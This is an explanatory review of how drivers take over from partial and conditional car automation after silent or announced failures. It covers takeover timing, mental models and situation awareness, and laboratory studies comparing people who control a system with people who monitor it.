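# Driver takeover after automation failure: passive supervision, mental models and recovery

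## What a supervising driver must do when the system fails

Driver takeover happens when a person resumes manual control of a car that has been doing some or all of the driving. Many cars can now steer, accelerate and brake by themselves for long stretches, but they cannot handle every situation. The driver must take over when the automation fails or reaches its limits, and people sometimes do this late or badly. One explanation is that watching a car drive does not build or maintain the knowledge of its behaviour that a person needs to spot a failure and correct it. To test that explanation, researchers need a fairly exact account of what the driver has to do and what counts as a failure.

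### A stopped car on the motorway

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, behind a van on a motorway. The car steers and keeps its distance from the van, and the driver's job is to watch. The van moves into the next lane. In the space it leaves stands a broken-down car, 120 metres ahead. The system neither brakes nor gives a warning, and impact is four seconds away. The driver now has five things to do:

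1. Notice that something is wrong. There are two things to see, the stopped car and the fact that one's own car is not slowing down.
2. Understand that the car ahead is standing still, and that the automation is not going to deal with it.
3. Choose between braking and steering, which depends on the traffic alongside and behind.
4. Act, by getting a foot to the brake or hands to the wheel and then pressing or turning hard enough.
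5. Stabilise the car, so that it comes to a controlled stop or settles in its new lane without skidding or swerving back.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) divide the process in much the same way, but they count the return of hands and feet to the controls as a separate stage before braking or steering.

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver with four seconds to avoid a stationary obstacle is 120 metres from it. Under hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 56 metres to stop. A driver who relies on the brakes alone therefore has the remaining 64 metres, or about 2.1 seconds, to notice the failure, understand the situation, choose a response and get a foot on the pedal.

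The case is invented, but similar crashes have happened. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, describes two crashes in 2024 in which the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane moments before a Ford using partial automation reached a stationary car.

### Partial and conditional automation

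The driver's duties depend on the kind of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard source of vocabulary, defines six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself wherever a typically skilled person could).

At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed, but it can recognise and respond to only some of the objects and events on the road. The driver handles the rest and supervises the system the whole time. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all of the driving within set conditions, known as the operational design domain, such as slow traffic on a motorway in fair weather. The driver may look away, but must resume control when the system issues a takeover request. SAE International (2021) summarises the two duties in a one-page chart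 as "You must constantly supervise" at Level 2 and "When the feature requests, you must drive" at Level 3.

The standard calls the Level 3 driver "receptive", meaning that the driver can notice an alert without watching for it, as a person notices a fire alarm. A Level 2 driver cannot wait for an alert before responding to a failure. SAE International also specifies that a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover, but the Level 2 definition does not guarantee the driver any time to respond.

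The standard expects even a Level 3 driver to respond unprompted to an obvious mechanical fault, such as a burst tyre. A system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel can still be Level 2. The Fords in the two crashes had a hands-free system, and the NTSB describes it as partial automation, with the driver responsible for detecting hazards and automation failures. The levels describe the role that the design gives the driver, whatever the driver actually does, so someone who reads messages while a Level 2 system steers is still its supervisor and is neglecting that role.

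### Announced failures, silent failures and design limits

In an announced failure, the car warns the driver to resume control, but in a silent failure it gives no warning. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) lists three causes of silent failures: the system malfunctions, it reaches a limit it cannot detect, or it misclassifies or misses something on the road. In all three cases, the car's self-monitoring may fail along with its driving, so it gives no alert.

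Steering can fail silently, just as speed control did in the motorway case. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, give the example of lane markings that disappear or are covered. Steering then passes back to the driver without any signal. *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), from the international standards body ISO, gives the example of a driver in a construction zone who sees that the car is following lane markings that no longer apply, and overrides the steering. ISO classes this as a mandatory transition, even though the driver initiates it.

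Some Level 2 failures are announced, and some Level 3 failures are silent. SAE International describes a lane-keeping system whose camera breaks. The car displays a malfunction message and switches the feature off at the same moment, so the driver is warned but has to steer immediately.

The system in the motorway case may not have malfunctioned, because its designers may never have built it to brake for a stationary vehicle at that speed. The SAE standard uses the term "system failure" only for malfunctions, and excludes temporary lapses caused by the inherent design limits of a Level 1 or Level 2 system. By that definition, a car that keeps driving towards an obstacle its sensors were never meant to recognise has not had a system failure.

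The driver has the same five things to do during the four seconds whether the system has malfunctioned or reached a design limit, but the difference affects how well the driver can prepare. A design limit tends to appear in the same circumstances each time, so a driver can in principle learn to expect it, from the manual or from experience. A sensor that breaks at random can't be anticipated in this way. Mole and colleagues count both malfunctions and undetected design limits as silent failures, which fits the driver's position better than the narrower engineering definition does.

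### Where the clocks start and stop

Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. If there is no request, it runs from the start of the critical event. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the car would crash or leave its operating limits.

For comparison, a second car, with conditional automation, approaches the same broken-down vehicle at the same speed. Its system issues a takeover request seven seconds before the car would hit the vehicle. All the times in this table are invented.

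| Event | Conditional automation, with a request | Partial automation, without a request |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts (0 s) | The request sounds, 7 s before impact | The stopped car comes into view, 4 s before impact |
| Hands reach the wheel | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |
| First deliberate input; takeover time ends | 2.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Time left before impact | 4.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Impact if the driver does nothing | 7 s, the end of the time budget | 4 s; no request, so no time budget |

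The driver who receives a takeover request takes a second longer to respond but is in much less danger, with 135 metres left to stop and a need for only moderate braking of about 3.3 metres per second squared. The driver without a request has 75 metres left and must brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the second driver had also taken 2.5 seconds, even braking at 8 metres per second squared would have ended in a collision at about 48 km/h.

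This is why researchers also measure takeover performance, meaning how well the driver controls the car after resuming. The usual measures are whether the car crashes, how much safety margin remains, how hard the driver brakes and how steady the steering is. A quick response can be a poor one, for instance a swerve into an occupied lane. Mole and colleagues argue that a reaction time says little about safety until one knows the car's speed and heading and the width of the road. For steering failures they prefer the time that remains before the car crosses the edge of its lane:

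time to lane crossing at takeover = time to lane crossing at failure − reaction time

If a fault would carry the car over the edge in 4.7 seconds and the driver responds after 1.7 seconds, the margin is 3.0 seconds. If a sharper fault would carry it over in 2 seconds, the same response time would leave a margin of only 0.3 seconds.

Without a takeover request, it is unclear when to start timing the driver's response. In the motorway case, timing could start when the van begins to move over, when the stopped car becomes visible, or when a working system would have begun to brake. Starting half a second earlier adds half a second to every measured takeover time, even though the drivers behave no differently. Even with a request, the starting point can be unclear. Zhang and colleagues excluded from their review any experiment in which the hazard and the request appeared at different moments,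 because nobody could tell whether drivers had responded to the hazard or the request.

Researchers also disagree about when to stop timing a takeover. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) found two definitions of "the start of manual driving" in the literature. Under the first, manual driving starts when the driver shows physical readiness, for example by putting their hands back on the wheel. Under the second, it starts with the driver's first conscious input, which experimenters usually detect as a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues use the second because they regard putting hands back on the wheel as closer to a reflex than a decision. BSI (2023), the British standards body, similarly requires a "significant intentional intervention", but it accepts turning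 off the automation with a switch as well as steering or using the pedals. In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

In the table, timing a takeover by hands on the wheel rather than by driver input changes the result by 0.8 seconds in one case and 0.6 in the other, so takeover times from different laboratories are comparable only if the definitions match. The hands-on-wheel measure also doesn't work for the many partial systems that require the driver to hold the wheel throughout, because the driver's hands are already there when the system fails.

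### Mental models and situation awareness

Explanations of why takeovers go wrong often draw on two ideas from psychology, mental models and situation awareness. A mental model is a person's internal representation of how a system works, used to predict what it will do next. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening now. The usual definition, from Mica Endsley, divides it into three parts: perceiving one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting how they will change in the near future. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) adopts this definition.

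A mental model differs from situation awareness mainly in how long it lasts. A driver's mental model might include the knowledge that the car follows moving traffic well but may not react to a stationary vehicle, and the driver keeps that knowledge between trips. Situation awareness is the driver's picture of the road at a given moment, such as a van moving over, a stopped car behind it and a lorry close on the left. That picture goes out of date within seconds.

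A driver can have good situation awareness without an accurate mental model of the automation, or the reverse. A driver who knows that the system may not brake for stationary vehicles but is looking at a phone won't see the van move. Another may be watching the road and see the stopped car at once, but lose two seconds waiting for the car to brake because it always has before. The two also depend on each other. Drivers need some model of how an automated car behaves to predict what it will do next, and they presumably revise that model when the car does something they did not expect.

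Researchers measure mental models by testing what people know about what the system does and where its limits lie. According to Merat and colleagues, they have mostly measured situation awareness in automated cars by where drivers look, because that is easy to record. Gaze data can show that a driver looked at the stopped car, but not what the driver expected to happen.

### In, on and out of the loop

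The phrase "out of the loop" refers to the control loop, the cycle of sensing and correcting that keeps a car in its lane. Some writers used it for any driver who was not steering, others only for drivers who were not paying attention. Merat and colleagues, a working group of researchers and car manufacturers from Europe, North America and Japan, proposed definitions that keep the two apart:

- In the loop: the driver physically controls the vehicle and monitors the driving situation.
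- On the loop: the driver monitors the driving situation but does not physically control the vehicle.
- Out of the loop: the driver does not monitor the driving situation, whether or not he or she physically controls the vehicle.

A Level 2 driver who supervises the system properly is "on the loop", while a person who daydreams while driving manually is "out of the loop". Merat and colleagues treat these states as regions of a continuum because a car can steer for the driver and still let them feel some of the forces through the wheel.

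In these definitions, monitoring the driving situation includes monitoring the automation's actions and current state as well as the traffic. Merat and colleagues hold that the driver must not only pay attention but also understand how the situation will develop. On a strict reading, a driver who watches the road continuously but misunderstands what the car is about to do is not fully on the loop, even though an eye-tracking camera would classify that driver as attentive.

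Research on out-of-the-loop drivers also risks circular reasoning. Merat and colleagues want to separate being out of the loop from its effects on driving, but they also suggest that researchers can assume drivers are out of the loop if they respond worse to an impending collision than they would in manual driving. Experimenters who infer the state from a poor response cannot then cite it as the cause of that response. The same caution applies to the psychologist Christopher Wickens's term "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity", which refers to people's poor response to unexpected automation failure once they have stopped taking part in the task.

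### Which situation the research covers

Most research on takeover concerns failures that the system announces in conditional automation. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on conditional automation alone, but Mole and colleagues knew of very few studies of how drivers steer after a failure with no alert.

The larger body of research applies only indirectly to supervised driving. Its participants could often do something else until a sound or light signalled that they had to drive, so the experiments provide little evidence about the first of the five steps, noticing that something is wrong. Their task may also be harder than supervised driving in one respect, because a person who looks up from a video has to take in the whole traffic scene afresh, while a supervisor should already be watching it. Adding a second or two to the takeover times from these experiments therefore doesn't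 give a reliable estimate for a driver whose car gives no warning.

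## Why watching may not build the model that recovery needs

In the mental-model account, supervising drivers recover badly because people learn how a machine behaves mainly by operating it. A driver who turns the wheel expects a certain response, sees what the car does, and corrects the expectation if the two differ. A driver who only watches makes no inputs, and so misses most of those corrections. Rival explanations include wandering attention, misplaced trust, and a loss of fine control over steering and braking. Some critics doubt that explanations of this kind explain anything.

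### How driving corrects a driver's model

Suppose a driver has learned that turning the wheel 10 degrees swings the car's nose round at 2 degrees per second. One morning a soft tyre cuts the response to 1.5 degrees per second. The driver turns the wheel, sees the car run slightly wide, turns it further and, after a few bends, comes to expect the weaker response. If u is the steering input, k the car's true response to each degree of steering, and k′ the driver's estimate of that response, then:

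prediction error = (k − k′) × u

Here the error is (0.15 − 0.20) × 10, or −0.5 degrees per second, which gives the driver reason to lower the estimate. If the driver makes no input, u is zero and so is the error, however wrong the estimate is.

A supervising driver is somewhat better off, because the automation is still steering and the driver can see the wheel turn and the road swing past. But when the car runs wide, the driver has to judge by eye how far the automation turned the wheel to tell whether the tyre is soft or the automation steered too little. The account therefore predicts that people still learn by watching, but more slowly and less exactly than by steering.

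### What controlling and monitoring each offer

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The effects of participatory mode and task workload*, asked whether people detect a failure better when they control a system or when they monitor an autopilot that controls it. In a follow-up, Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, listed three advantages of being in control:

- **A less variable internal model.** By "internal model" they meant a person's sense of how the system responds to inputs. If that sense is consistent, a small departure from normal stands out.
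- **The chance to test a hypothesis by acting.** A driver who suspects a soft tyre can move the wheel a little and see what happens.
- **More sensory channels.** The person in control has proprioception, the sense of position and force in the muscles and joints, as well as vision.

They also listed two advantages of monitoring:

- **A stronger visual signal.** People who are steering tend to correct for a fault, which makes it harder to see. Someone watching an autopilot that doesn't adapt sees the full deviation.
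- **Lower workload.** A person who doesn't have to steer has more attention to spare for spotting failures.

Some of these advantages can disappear. Proprioception may add little, because people are less sensitive to it than to what they see. The monitor has a clearer view only if the autopilot doesn't correct for the fault, and many automatic systems do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. A lane-keeping system that steers against the pull of a soft tyre would keep the car centred, and the driver would see nothing wrong until the system reached its limit.

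In both experiments, people detected failures faster when controlling than when monitoring. They were slightly less accurate when controlling in the first experiment, but more accurate in the follow-up. In the follow-up, practice at controlling also made people better at monitoring later, while practice at monitoring improved their control only briefly, if at all.

### The car, the traffic and the automation

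Kessel and Wickens were concerned with how a system responds to inputs. A supervising driver needs a model of the car's dynamics, but also models of the current traffic and of the automation's behaviour and limits. A passive role could harm each of these models in a different way.

Today's drivers built their model of how a car responds by driving manually. They resemble the participants who controlled first and then monitored, who did better than those who had only monitored. Passive supervision could let that model go out of date as tyres, load and road surface change, and it could leave future drivers, who may do little manual driving, without a good model. Bainbridge reported a similar concern in industry, where former manual operators were monitoring automated plants with skills that later generations could not be expected to have.

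A good model of the dynamics also helps with only some failures. In the laboratory, the failure changed how the system responded to inputs. But when a car's automation doesn't brake for a stopped vehicle, the car still responds normally to the pedals and the wheel. The driver has to notice that the car isn't braking, and a fine sense of the steering helps little with that.

Drivers have to keep rebuilding their model of the present traffic. Bainbridge used the term "working storage" for what an operator keeps in mind about the current state of a plant. It consists more of predictions and decisions that will be useful later than of raw readings, and it takes time to build up. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. The equivalent in a car is knowing that you can't move left until the lorry has passed,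 rather than just having seen the lorry. Manual drivers reach such conclusions because they need them to choose a speed and a lane, but a supervisor can watch the same lorry without reaching any.

Steering by hand also makes drivers look at the road. Merat and colleagues point out that drivers have to look ahead more often at higher speeds and on busier roads to stay in lane. Automated steering removes that need. However, they wrote in 2018 that people commonly suggested, without concrete evidence, that automation makes drivers less able to intervene.

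The comparison between controlling and watching does not apply to learning the automation's limits, because the automation is off when a person drives by hand. Drivers learn those limits by watching the system, overriding it or reading about it. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* describes how a driver's mental model of the system becomes more accurate with use, but adds that a driver who misunderstands the display may form an inaccurate one.

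Reliable automation gives drivers few examples of failure. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, uses the term "black swan" for a failure so rare that users do not consider that it will happen to them, and gives an illustrative rate of 0.1%. If a system fails on one trip in 1,000 and a driver makes 500 trips a year, the chance of a year without a failure is 0.999^500, or about 61%. At one failure in 10,000 trips, it is about 95%. A year without a failure gives the driver good evidence that failures are rare but does not show which circumstances cause them.

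### Noticing, understanding and acting

Wickens's term "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" covers several different breakdowns. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a lecture at NASA, divides them into three:

- **Noticing.** People stop monitoring a system that has been reliable, and miss the first sign of trouble. His example is a China Airlines flight whose crew failed to monitor engine thrust before the aircraft went into a roll.
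- **Understanding.** People see that something is wrong but do not know what the system is doing or why, so they respond late or incorrectly.
- **Acting.** People have relied on the automation for so long that their manual skills have faded, as happens to pilots who rarely fly by hand.

In the motorway case from the previous section, a driver could miss the stopped car, see it but wait for the automation to brake, or swerve and lose control. The mental-model account mainly concerns understanding. Inattention better explains missing the car, and fading skill better explains losing control, so a bad takeover alone doesn't show that the driver's model was poor.

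Wickens gives two reasons why understanding suffers under automation. First, people remember actions and answers they have produced themselves better than those produced for them, which is known as the "generation effect". Second, many systems do not show what they are doing. Addressing the first problem requires the person to do more of the task, but better information about the system could help even people who remain passive.

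An air traffic control experiment in the same lecture supports the case for better information. The 48 participants, all with air traffic control experience, used an aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks without an error, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought two aircraft too close together. The half of the participants who had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes in profile coped much better with this first failure and answered more questions about the airspace correctly. The aid did the same work for both groups, so a lack of active control can't explain the difference.

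### Skill and knowledge lost through disuse

Bainbridge's paper is the classic account of how automation can undermine the person who supervises it. She wrote about process plants, such as chemical works, and took some examples from flight decks. Her central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate, including emergencies.

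Manual skill deteriorates without use, especially the judgement of how much to do and when. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. They also have to wait for feedback after each adjustment, and can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their last correction. A takeover usually happens because something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual but may have less.

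Knowledge also fades, because people retrieve what they know less efficiently when they seldom use it. Bainbridge argued that operators develop working knowledge of a process only through use and feedback, so those who learn the theory in a classroom without practice will probably not understand or remember much of it. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

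The argument applies only partly to cars. A plant operator may go for long periods without manual control, but many drivers use partial automation on the motorway and drive by hand at either end of the trip, so they regularly practise ordinary steering and braking. They don't practise emergency swerves, but most people rarely do so when driving without automation either. Disuse is a more serious problem for drivers' knowledge of the automation, because they may read once that it doesn't respond to stationary vehicles and not need that fact for years.

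In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) extends Bainbridge's argument to artificial intelligence. She argues that systems built by machine learning are harder to form a mental model of than older automation because they have no explicit rules to inspect. Even their developers often do not know which features of a situation the system is using. Such systems can also change over time, so an accurate mental model can become wrong. In a car, this could happen after a software update that changes how the system responds to lane markings.

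Endsley also describes an "automation conundrum" in which supervisors become less likely to have the awareness they need to take over as automation increases and becomes more reliable. People are also poor judges of their own awareness, and drivers who cannot tell that theirs has dropped have no reason to start looking harder. In a meta-analysis of 37 studies that Endsley cites, people's ratings of their situation awareness corresponded very poorly with objective measures. She also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported increased complacency.

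### Inattention and declining vigilance

A driver with an accurate model of the automation can still fail through inattention. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She concluded that people cannot reliably monitor for rare faults, so automatic alarms must do it.

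Long periods of watching can also make drivers sleepy, which researchers call passive fatigue. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of warnings that use smell and sound, took this into account by having participants monitor the road, with no other task, during 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving before the takeover.

Attention can also explain why people in control detect failures faster. Bainbridge observed that manual operators notice abnormal readings on the instruments they use for control, but may be as poor as anyone else at noticing changes on other instruments. On this view, steering helps drivers detect failures because it directs their eyes to the road, whether or not it improves their mental model.

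This explanation has limits. The half-hour figure comes from tasks in which almost nothing happens, whereas traffic on a busy motorway changes constantly. Inattention also does not easily explain why some drivers in test-track experiments looked straight at a hazard and still hit it. They may have looked without taking the hazard in, as people sometimes do, but showing this requires a measure of attention other than the crash itself.

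### Misplaced trust and expectation mismatch

Alternatively, drivers may see the hazard but wait because they believe the car will deal with it. This is expectation mismatch, and it can result from a sensible inference. The car has slowed for hundreds of vehicles, and a driver who braked for every one of them would get no benefit from the system. In the motorway case, waiting one second to see whether the car will brake uses up 30 of the 64 metres available before the driver must brake hard.

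Trust is a broader idea and a less precise guide to behaviour. Wickens distinguishes trust, an attitude, from dependence, what people do, and reports that the two are often weakly correlated. People with a heavy workload may rely on a system they distrust, and others do a task themselves because they enjoy it. Whether a driver will brake in time therefore cannot be predicted from their answers to a trust questionnaire.

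Expectation mismatch overlaps with the mental-model account, because a wrong prediction about the automation comes from a wrong or incomplete model of it. They differ on the cause of the error, which is a lack of inputs and corrections in the mental-model account and a long record of success in the expectation account. Watching the system more carefully would not correct the expectation if the system never failed while the driver was watching.

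One way to separate these causes is to keep the driver steering while the automation helps. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) considers both haptic shared control, in which the driver continuously corrects the automation's steering, and traded control, in which the driver intervenes only when necessary. If recovery suffers because drivers make no inputs, those using shared control should recover better. If it suffers because of the automation's record of success, they could still come to expect too much of the system, although their hands would already be on the wheel when it failed.

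### Loss of steering and braking calibration

Drivers who notice and understand the failure may still steer or brake badly. In *Getting back into the loop*, a review of research on perception and movement, Mole, Lappi and Giles (2019) describe manual driving as a continuous loop in which drivers coordinate where they look with how they steer. This loop lets them respond quickly as conditions change, but monitoring the automation interrupts it.

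This could matter when the car's speed has changed. For a given angle of the front wheels, a car's sideways acceleration rises roughly with the square of its speed. Suppose a driver last steered at 72 km/h and takes over at 108 km/h. The same turn of the wheel now produces about 2.25 times as much sideways acceleration. A driver who had steered throughout would have adjusted gradually as the car sped up. Mole, Markkula and colleagues (2019), in *Drivers Fail to Calibrate to Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving*, found that drivers did not make this kind of adjustment while the car was driving itself. Optic flow is the apparent motion of the scene past a moving observer.

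Calibration is close to what Kessel and Wickens meant by an internal model, but it can change within a single trip and involves little conscious knowledge. A driver could describe the automation's limits perfectly and still turn the wheel too far. Drivers may also recover gradually after they resume control. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, which recorded drivers' gaze and muscle activity, presents a model in which their behaviour keeps changing during the takeover.

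A simulator study gives some support to treating the timing of a takeover separately from its quality. In *The Human Factors of Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, Louw (2017) used simulated fog and extra tasks to take drivers further out of the loop. The further out they were, the later they took over in critical events, but they controlled the car no worse afterwards. Drivers who had been using automation still controlled the car less well in critical events than those driving manually. Distraction may have delayed the takeover while the interruption to steering reduced its quality, but the comparison doesn't rule out other causes.

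### Do these constructs explain anything?

An investigator who attributes a crash to the driver's "complacency" may be saying only that the driver did not respond to something an alert driver would have noticed. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) make this criticism of much of the field in *Human factors and folk models*. They argue that complacency replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts. They add that such "folk models" cannot be falsified and that people apply them to situations they were not meant to cover. They would prefer researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on the characteristics of people's performance.

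In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the constructs of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, that the constructs are distinct from performance, and that evidence can falsify claims about them. For instance, a researcher can measure awareness before a failure and then test whether low awareness predicts a poor response.

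That reply answers the charge of circularity only for studies that take such measurements, and the evidence from those studies is modest. Wickens and others combined 18 studies to test what he calls the lumberjack effect ("the higher the tree, the harder it falls"), in which more automation improves performance while it works but makes it worse when the automation fails. They found this pattern, along with lower situation awareness at higher degrees of automation. Wickens describes the effect on situation awareness as weak, though statistically significant, and says that its correlation with performance does not establish a cause.

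Contrary to the psychologists' predictions, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) reported no lumberjack effect among professional operators in a nuclear power plant simulation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) argued that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant had failed while the automated aid kept working. They also objected to the measure of situation awareness and the small number of crews. The valve objection is strong, because the theory concerns failures of the automation itself. But they also conceded that few studies had tested real operators in complex settings, and that the effect's relevance to such work remains an open question.

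A third position treats situation awareness as a property of the whole system. *Broken components versus broken systems* agrees that the concept would deserve Dekker's criticism if it treated people as broken components, and proposes a "distributed" version instead. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) still object to treating people as parts of a machine. They discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots did not know about the software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The manufacturer's failure to tell them explains much more than their poor mental model of the aircraft does.

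The mental-model account is more than a relabelling in one respect, because it predicts that practice at controlling a system should help people who later monitor it, and Kessel and Wickens's results could have contradicted this. But Kessel and Wickens inferred the internal model from how well people detected failures and did not measure it separately. Some of the same benefit might come from learning, while controlling, to pay more attention to the useful visual cues.

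### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different predictions about drivers who watch the road, drivers who have been told the system's limits, and drivers who have already experienced a failure. Wickens recommends both explaining how a system can fail and exposing people to a failure during training, which he calls "inoculation". He also notes that people learn more robustly from experience than from description. A real takeover may involve several of these problems at once, but the table covers each one separately.

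| Explanation | Driver who is watching the road | Driver who has been told the limits | Driver who has already met a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor mental model from a passive role | Still responds worse than someone who has been driving | Improves a little; more with practice | Improves for similar failures |
| Inattention and declining vigilance | Responds about as well as a manual driver, if truly attentive | Improves only if the warning makes the driver watch more closely | Improves at first, then declines on long, uneventful drives |
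| Misplaced trust or expectation mismatch | May see the hazard and wait for the car to act | Improves if the driver believes the warning and recognises the situation | Improves more than after a warning alone, at least in similar situations |
| Loss of calibration | Notices in time but may steer or brake badly at first | No improvement in control | Little improvement without recent manual driving in similar conditions |

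## Laboratory experiments comparing people who control with people who monitor

The mental-model account predicts that when a system fails, someone who has been watching it will respond worse than someone who has been controlling it, even if both are paying attention. Psychologists and engineers tested this with joysticks and flight simulators decades before cars could steer themselves, and their early results conflicted. Wickens and Kessel describe a 1969 experiment by Laurence Young in which people who watched someone else control a display took two to five times as long to detect a change in the system as people controlling it. They also describe a study of simulated landings in which the people monitoring did better than the people controlling.

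### A joystick that changes its response

Kessel and Wickens's transfer experiment is the most direct laboratory test of whether controlling a system teaches people something that helps them monitor it later. The task was to keep a cursor on a target that moved across a small screen along a partly predictable path. In the manual condition, the participant moved the cursor with a joystick. In the automatic condition, the participant watched an autopilot move it with a built-in delay and a little random error. Random disturbances also moved the cursor in both conditions, so it never stayed exactly on the target.

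The "failure" was a sudden change in how the cursor responded to control inputs. A held joystick set the cursor moving at a certain speed and also made it accelerate. The balance between the two depended on a number, a. If the cursor starts at rest and the stick stays one unit off centre, then after t seconds:

cursor speed = (1 − a) + a × t

Normally a was 0.3, so the cursor would start at a speed of 0.7 and reach 1.3 after two seconds. In a failure a jumped to 0.9, and the same stick movement would start the cursor at only 0.1 but bring its speed to 1.9 after two seconds. Letting go of the stick at that point would remove only the initial speed, leaving the cursor drifting at 0.6 in the normal system and 1.8 in the failed one. The cursor was therefore slow to start and hard to stop after a failure, so the person steering had to begin each correction early.

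Participants pulled a trigger on the joystick when they thought the response had changed, and the system then returned to normal. If they missed the change, the system began to return to normal after six seconds. The computer introduced failures at random intervals, but only when the cursor was close to the target, because otherwise the cursor sometimes jumped and revealed the failure.

### Three groups over six days

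Kessel and Wickens tested 18 male students in three groups of six. Each student took part on six consecutive days, divided into two three-day sessions.

| Group | First session (days 1–3) | Second session (days 4–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling, then monitoring | Joystick | Autopilot |
| Monitoring, then controlling | Autopilot | Joystick |
| Monitoring throughout | Autopilot | Autopilot |

Each session began with a day of training, in which participants practised with both the normal and the failed system and saw the change from one to the other. On each of the next two days, they completed 15 data-collection trials of two and a half minutes, with an average of five failures per trial, or one every 30 seconds. In ten of each day's 15 trials, they also had to keep a second, unstable cursor centred with the left hand.

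Kessel and Wickens measured how quickly people detected failures and how accurately. Their accuracy measure gave credit for detections and took it away for false alarms. It ran from 0.5, which is guessing, to 1.0, which is perfect. They also combined accuracy and speed into one score:

performance score = 10 × accuracy − detection time in seconds

Someone with an accuracy of 0.90 and a detection time of 3.0 seconds would score 6.0. Kessel and Wickens admit that the weighting is somewhat arbitrary, but it makes little difference here, because the controllers were both faster and more accurate than the monitors in the first session. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). The left-hand task made detection worse, especially for the controllers, who still outperformed the monitors.

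After the switch, people who had spent three days controlling were better monitors than people who were monitoring for the first time. Greater familiarity with the laboratory does not seem to explain the difference, because the group that monitored throughout had spent just as long there and did not improve in the second session.

Practice in the opposite order helped much less. On their first day of testing with the joystick, people who had monitored first did much better than people who had never seen the task. This advantage was gone by the second day, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

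### How much the internal model explains

The earlier study by Wickens and Kessel used five students from a flight training course, who all alternated between controlling and monitoring. That design makes it hard to tell what people learn, because each person has the same knowledge in both roles, and any difference between trials may come from something else, such as the feel of the stick. The later experiment solved this problem by using separate groups. When its controllers switched to monitoring, they no longer had the feel of the stick, so whatever still helped them must have been something they had learned.

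Each person's detection rates in the earlier results also look less favourable to controllers. Without the left-hand task, the five students detected an average of 48% of failures within six seconds when controlling and 69% when monitoring. False-alarm rates were similar, at about 12% and 14%. Wickens and Kessel call the controllers "only slightly less accurate", which is fair on their combined measure of hits and false alarms. But for a supervisor, missing half of the failures is a bigger problem than taking a little longer to report them.

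Monitors performed almost the same in both studies, although in theory separating the groups should have lowered their scores, because the monitors then had no experience of controlling the system. Controllers did better when the groups were separate, so the gap between controlling and monitoring grew to about five times its earlier size. Kessel and Wickens suggest that the students who alternated had learned visual cues as monitors and then relied on them too much as controllers, neglecting the feel of the stick. That is possible, but it does not fit well with their own finding that practice at monitoring did no harm to later controlling. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since one study had five people and the other had six per group.

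In the second session, people using the joystick still detected failures better than monitors who had practiced with it for three days. A learned model therefore can't explain the whole advantage, and something about being in control at that moment also helped.

Kessel and Wickens suspected that proprioception helped people who were controlling a system detect failures. According to *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on failure detection, they tested this by comparing a joystick that moved freely with one that had 520 grams of resistance. They expected people to do worse with the free-moving stick, but performance was no worse. This suggests that force on the hand was not the important cue, although someone holding a free-moving stick can still feel where it is.

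Kessel and Wickens (1982) conclude in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, the journal version of the transfer experiment, that monitors with manual experience rely on different perceptual cues from monitors without it. Controlling may therefore have taught people what to look at, how the system responds, or both. The experiment shows that people can learn something useful by controlling that they did not learn by watching for the same number of days.

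The experiment tests only the first task a driver faces in a takeover, which is noticing that something is wrong. Participants knew what the failure would be because they had practised with it, and they expected one every half-minute. Pulling the trigger also ended the failure, so they had nothing to diagnose and no recovery to perform.

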